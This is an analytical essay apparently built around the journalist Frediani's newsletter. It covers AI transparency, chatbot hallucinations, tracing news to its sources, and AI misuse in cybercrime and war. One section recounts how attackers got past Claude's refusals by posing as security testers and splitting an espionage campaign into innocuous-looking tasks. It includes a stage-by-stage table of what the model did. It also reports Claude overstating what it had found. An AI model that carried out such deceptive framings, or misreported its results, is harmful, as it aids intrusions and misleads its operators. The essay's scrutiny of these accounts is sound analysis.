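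Part of this fall is due to changes in the measurement. The researchers changed the items that year and made several stricter, and fewer companies supplied their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Rankings are less sensitive to such changes because every company faced the same items. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI dropped from second place in 2023 to fifth in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all scored zero for basic information about the model itself, such as size and architecture, so Frediani's 2023 complaint still held on these points.

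Companies that let anyone download their models are often no more open about their training data than other companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable downloadable models and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The monument in Genoa

Issue 182 also includes a small test by Frediani. Mistral had just released a chatbot, Le Chat, along with a new model that the company said was fluent in Italian and had a thorough grasp of cultural context. Frediani, who comes from Genoa, asked the chatbot about a famous monument there. It answered in good Italian but mixed up the details, and it gave a non-existent link to the website of a supposed municipality that has been a district of Genoa for decades.

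Security professionals and AI researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a false statement from a model that is worded as confidently as a true one. Models produce text that is likely but not necessarily true. Italian municipalities' website addresses follow a common pattern, so a model can produce a convincing address for a town that has no website. The model may have called the district a municipality for a similar reason. Genoa absorbed nineteen neighbouring towns in 1926, and if the district was one of them, older texts correctly call it a municipality.

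Frediani thought that someone who did not know the area would have had great difficulty spotting the errors. This is convincing for the details, which were plausible and which a stranger could not compare with anything, but less so for the link, which anyone could have clicked. Still, a reader who sees a dead link may assume that the site is down, and many readers will take a link as a sign that the answer has a source.

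One test can establish that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs. Frediani's result refutes any claim that the chatbot was reliable about Italian monuments, but it cannot show whether Mistral's model was worse than its competitors. She told readers that her warning was about language models in general. That wider claim needs other evidence, which larger tests have since provided. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists grade about 3,000 answers that four leading AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious problems with sources in 31% of the answers.

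At the end of the issue she listed, without comment, a paper called *Hallucination is inevitable*. In it, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove that any language model will answer some questions wrongly. They construct a set of correct answers that differs from any model's output on at least one question. The proof does not show how common such questions are in ordinary use, and a product can still look up facts or decline to answer.

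Frediani wrote that if she were a teacher, she would take the faulty answers to school and ask her students to find every error and explain how they had reconstructed the correct information.

### Tracing information to its source

Frediani wanted news organisations to make that kind of checking easier for everyone. In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, and much of the discussion was about how to trace and label artificial material. Frediani proposed putting more effort into tracing verified information. In extracts from a longer article, printed in issue 182, she imagined a "signpost" on each small piece of information, often a link to the source. Where a link was impossible or insufficient, the journalist would add notes on the context. Each news outlet could keep a "source transparency hub" where readers could follow information from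 its source to the published item. She stressed that she was proposing a method, which technology might later support.

In the signpost for a photograph of a flooded street, for instance, a newspaper might state who took the photograph and when, how the paper obtained it, and which buildings its staff used to confirm the location. A reader could then compare those buildings with a street map.

The method's main advantage is that it still works when nobody can recognise artificial material. In issue 155 Frediani quoted the entrepreneur Ben Parr, who ran a GPT-4 text through two AI detectors, both of which classified it as entirely human. Labels are unreliable too, because people who want to deceive will leave them off. A signpost also helps against false claims by humans, and a newsroom can start using it without waiting for AI companies or lawmakers.

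Other journalists had similar ideas. In June 2024, a guide from the European fact-checkers' network, EFCSN (2024), passed on experts' advice to publish the steps of each analysis with links to the sources. When the magazine Le Scienze asked its readers what would make it more trustworthy, 88% chose direct links to sources (VareseNews, 2019). But readers of a science magazine probably care more about sources than most people do, and those who ask for links may not open them.

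The method takes time, which small newsrooms lack, and it can't be fully applied to confidential sources, because a detailed trail might expose them. Forgers can also invent documents and link to them, so readers still have to decide whether to trust the final source. Writers can easily leave out the trail, as Frediani did in her own test. She did not print her question or the chatbot's answer, or name the monument, so her readers could not repeat the test.

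Since Frediani wrote, it has also become harder for readers to trace news to its source. Many people now get their news from AI systems that summarise it, and the Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) found that these systems often obscure where the information came from. Even if a newspaper documents every step of its work, readers may see only a summary with no links.

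## AI in the hands of criminals and states

Nobody can test a break-in the way Frediani could test Mistral's chatbot, by typing a question into it. When criminals or spies use a language model, the company that runs it holds much of the evidence in its logs, and outsiders learn what the company decides to tell them.

News reports often fail to distinguish between three uses of AI. A fraudster may have a chatbot translate an email or correct a short program. A hacker may set an AI agent on a company's network to find a way in, collect passwords and copy files with little supervision. An army may use software to choose which people and buildings to bomb. The fraudster and the hacker are both carrying out cyberattacks, though the model does far more of the hacker's work. The main questions about the army's software, which is not used for a cyberattack, are how often it picks the wrong people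 and who checks its choices.

### Help with ordinary tasks

On 25 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, *Un anno di guerra cyber* (Frediani, 2023) reported the doubts of Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who had stopped the WannaCry attack. Hutchins thought ChatGPT was bad at complex code. He said it could sometimes produce a crude version of one component of a malicious program, but nothing close to a working whole. He also thought criminals didn't need it to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, because they could already produce them in quantity. But he said it might help troll farms, as well as scammers who have to keep up a conversation with their victims.

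The doubts were Hutchins's. Frediani left the matter open, heading the item "Much ado about nothing?" and asking readers to send her any authoritative opinions to the contrary. His verdict on code was about one early model and no longer holds for later ones. He was right that phishers never had trouble producing enough messages, but clumsy Italian used to give many foreign fraudsters away, and a language model removes that clue.

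That summer criminals began to advertise their own chatbots. WormGPT, the best known, lacked ChatGPT's restrictions, so its users did not need a jailbreak. Senza Linea, an Italian site relaying research by the security company Kaspersky, describes it as an effective tool for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Kaspersky also found websites and Telegram adverts that offered fake access to WormGPT to cheat other criminals. A count of adverts would therefore overstate how many criminals had the tool, though the scammers evidently expected many to want it.

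Joint research published by Microsoft and OpenAI on 14 February 2024 found that groups linked to Russian military intelligence, Iran's Revolutionary Guard and the governments of China and North Korea had used AI tools to research targets and improve scripts, according to Diálogo Américas. Microsoft called these uses "early-stage, incremental moves", Fortune (2024) reported. All the cases involved the two companies' own models, so groups that used other models would not have appeared. The companies promised to act against hackers' accounts, share what they learned about state groups with the industry and inform the public of important developments, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

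Reletter shows only a handful of Frediani's titles, too few to tell whether she wrote about WormGPT, the 2024 research or the larger case that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was misusing Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

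Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers had to mislead it. They claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked harmless on its own. The sustained activity eventually led to the campaign's detection, but by then it was well under way.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the human operators did |
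|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and services, several targets at once | Very little |
| Getting in | Found vulnerabilities, wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
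| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up each step, so that work could resume later | Apparently handed access to other teams |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on it. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The tools were mostly standard open-source programs that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The attackers wrote the software that connected these tools to Claude. Other groups could therefore imitate the campaign more easily than one that depended on secret malware.

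Claude also hallucinated, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The most quoted figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. The report applies it to both "tactical operations" and "tactical work", and puts the humans' part at 10 to 20% of "total effort". Measured by time, the operator's share in the two examples above ranges from about 1% to 14%. Measured by individual actions, a program issuing several commands a second would account for nearly all of the work. Neither measure includes the time that people spent building the attack software. Anthropic mentions the pace of activity and the volume of requests as its basis but shows no calculation,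 so the figure is best read as "most of the hands-on work".

Anthropic's first announcement also misstated the request rate as thousands per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Either rate is too fast for a person typing, so the correction doesn't undermine the main claim, but no outsider had the data to catch the mistake or confirm the new number.

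### Checking Anthropic's account

Several experts objected within days. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. The researcher Kevin Beaumont thought the attackers had invented nothing new. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the real aim was to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Others complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which other defenders could use to search their own logs for the same intruder.

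Tentler's doubt was reasonable in 2025, when ordinary users got refusals and invented answers every day. But Anthropic had described those same failings, along with a low success rate, and models have since improved so much that the general doubt about their ability no longer holds. Beaumont's point is compatible with the report, in which Anthropic stressed that the tools were standard and said the novelty was in how the attackers ran them. LeCun's employer published open models and had its own interest in the argument, and a motive to exaggerate does not show that Anthropic did.

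The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because they would have let others check part of the story without trusting Anthropic. Addresses and domain names would have been more useful than the fingerprint of a common network scanner, which matches thousands of innocent testers.

Anthropic also did not publish the evidence for its attribution, meaning its judgement of who carried out the attack and how sure it was. In the shorter announcement, which Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* quotes, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report states this as a fact, without the confidence level. Anthropic may well have had good evidence, such as account details, working hours or the language of the instructions, but readers cannot tell which of these it had, or whether they pointed to a government or only to a country.

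It was already difficult to identify who was behind an attack before AI agents. In February 2023 Frediani reported Google's finding that ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, had become so specialised that their tactics mixed and investigators had more trouble telling who was responsible. She also joked that security companies had given hacker groups enough names to fill a calendar.

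AI agents probably make it harder for victims to identify their attackers. Investigators recognise a group partly by the programs it writes and the habits of its members, and those clues weaken when a model writes the code and runs standard tools. The AI company may be better able than anyone else to name the attacker, because it sees the operators' instructions, which victims never see. But outsiders would struggle to check its conclusion, whereas in the Paragon case an independent laboratory could at least examine the phones.

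A company's report on the misuse of its own product can be good evidence of what people asked the product to do and how it responded. It is weaker evidence of what happened on the victims' networks, and it cannot show what the attackers did with other tools. It also covers only the misuse that the company noticed, so it does not show how common such attacks are. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, yet thought, without offering evidence, that the case "likely" reflected how attackers used other leading models too.

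It is embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that its own product carried out a break-in, which is a reason to believe the admission. But the company also stands to benefit from the report, which advertises Claude's capabilities and ends with a call for security teams to adopt AI for defence.

To let others check the account, Anthropic would need to publish the addresses and domains that the attackers used, the count behind the 80 to 90% figure, a sample of the instructions with the dangerous parts removed, and its reasons for naming China. Confirmation from even one victim would also help. But disclosing how Anthropic caught the group would help the next one avoid detection, and victims rarely want publicity. An outside auditor with confidential access to the logs could check most of the account without making those details or the victims' names public.

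### Later attacks and the search for software flaws

Anthropic published its next major report on 10 September 2026, three months after Frediani's death. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company described several malicious uses of Claude that it had disrupted over eight months, including a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign. Anthropic also said that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly used AI to orchestrate and execute large portions of attacks. This makes it less likely that the 2025 campaign was an isolated case, although the evidence again comes from one company looking at its own customers.

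Reuters also reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. This is a commercial dispute over copying a model from its answers, which doesn't involve breaking into anyone's network, so it should not be counted among AI-run cyberattacks.

Claude found vulnerabilities for the attackers in 2025, but defenders can also use it to find flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. In its report that year, Anthropic argued that the abilities hackers had misused also made Claude valuable for defence, and gave this as its reason for continuing to release such models.

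A claim that AI has found a software flaw is easier to check than an account of espionage. If the program's code is public, any competent programmer can examine the flaw and the fix. Outsiders then have to trust the finder only about how much of the search the model did.

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and AI speeds up that comparison. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the fix before someone uses the flaw against them. Attackers and defenders can use the same models, and the advantage may depend mostly on how quickly thousands of separate organisations can update their software.

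### Cyberwar and the choice of targets

Frediani's writing on war is easier to document than her views on criminal chatbots. She mainly argued that cyberattacks matter most before a war. In February 2023, a year into the invasion of Ukraine, she wrote that they perhaps reach their full potential when there is formally peace but underlying tensions are strong. She also reported that foreign help had been essential to Ukraine's digital defence.

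The same issue covered NoName057, a pro-Russian group that had knocked Italian websites offline by flooding them with requests. Frediani cited the security company Avast, which put the group's success rate at 40% and thought that a fifth of the successes the group claimed might not be its own work. She advised that if such attacks are mainly symbolic, defenders should not react in ways that help the attackers.

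Frediani developed the argument in the opening essay of *Il fronte cyber* (Angius, Doda and colleagues, 2024), dated 1 June 2024. She wrote that there had been continuous tactical activity in Ukraine and the Middle East, but no "cyber Pearl Harbor". Hackers had hit communications networks, but armies had damaged those networks more effectively by conventional means. She wanted the public to start supervising cyber units in peacetime, because it is very hard to do so during a war.

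AI agents might weaken part of this argument. Offensive operations suit the period before a war partly because they take a long time to prepare, as noted in a Geneva Centre for Security Policy study that Frediani summarised in *Guerra in Ucraina, i droni e l'Iran* (19 April 2024). If an agent can do in hours what used to take a team weeks, that reason is weaker. Agents don't affect her other reason, that bombs and direct control of territory disable a network more reliably. And the 2025 campaign was peacetime espionage, where she expected hacking to be most effective.

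Frediani was more wary of claims about military AI. In the April issue she wrote that its real uses and results were harder to assess than those of drones, and that it was more subject to hype and propaganda, including from vendors. She mentioned The Economist's report that Ukrainian companies such as Molfar offered AI systems for identifying targets, and found some of the examples rather disturbing. In her June essay she also blamed the lack of independent assessments on the fog of war and company marketing.

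Valori.it's *L'intelligenza artificiale va al fronte* (2024) recounts an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases, or some 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. Six insiders are a substantial source, but nobody outside the army can examine the system or recalculate its error rate.

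Valori.it also quotes Frediani's view that AI as a source of military power was central to the major powers' aims, while attempts to understand and regulate it remained fragmented. By 5 October 2025, chatbot makers had also taken on military work. Frediani relayed The Verge's report that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses in 2024 and then won a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had a contract of the same size and a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that works with intelligence agencies.

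Frediani also cited a Reuters report on an internal US Army memo describing fundamental security problems in a battlefield network that Palantir and the arms maker Anduril were building. The memo is useful evidence because it records a customer's private complaint, whereas most public statements in this field come from vendors.

In 2026 she published an issue called "AI goes to war (it was already there, but has something changed?)", with a photograph of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reletter gives only the title and photograph, not her answer to the question. Military use of AI was in the news that spring. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran.

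George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted on 5 March that the Pentagon had not clarified whether "target identification" meant summarising what is known about a building or proposing that the air force bomb it. In April, Signorelli wrote on Frediani's site that when speed becomes the priority, officers risk merely certifying the machine's decisions. The excerpt in Guerre di Rete's monthly round-up compares Claude and similar models, whose answers are easier to obtain but harder to verify, with Palantir's Maven, which makes users inspect data on a map.
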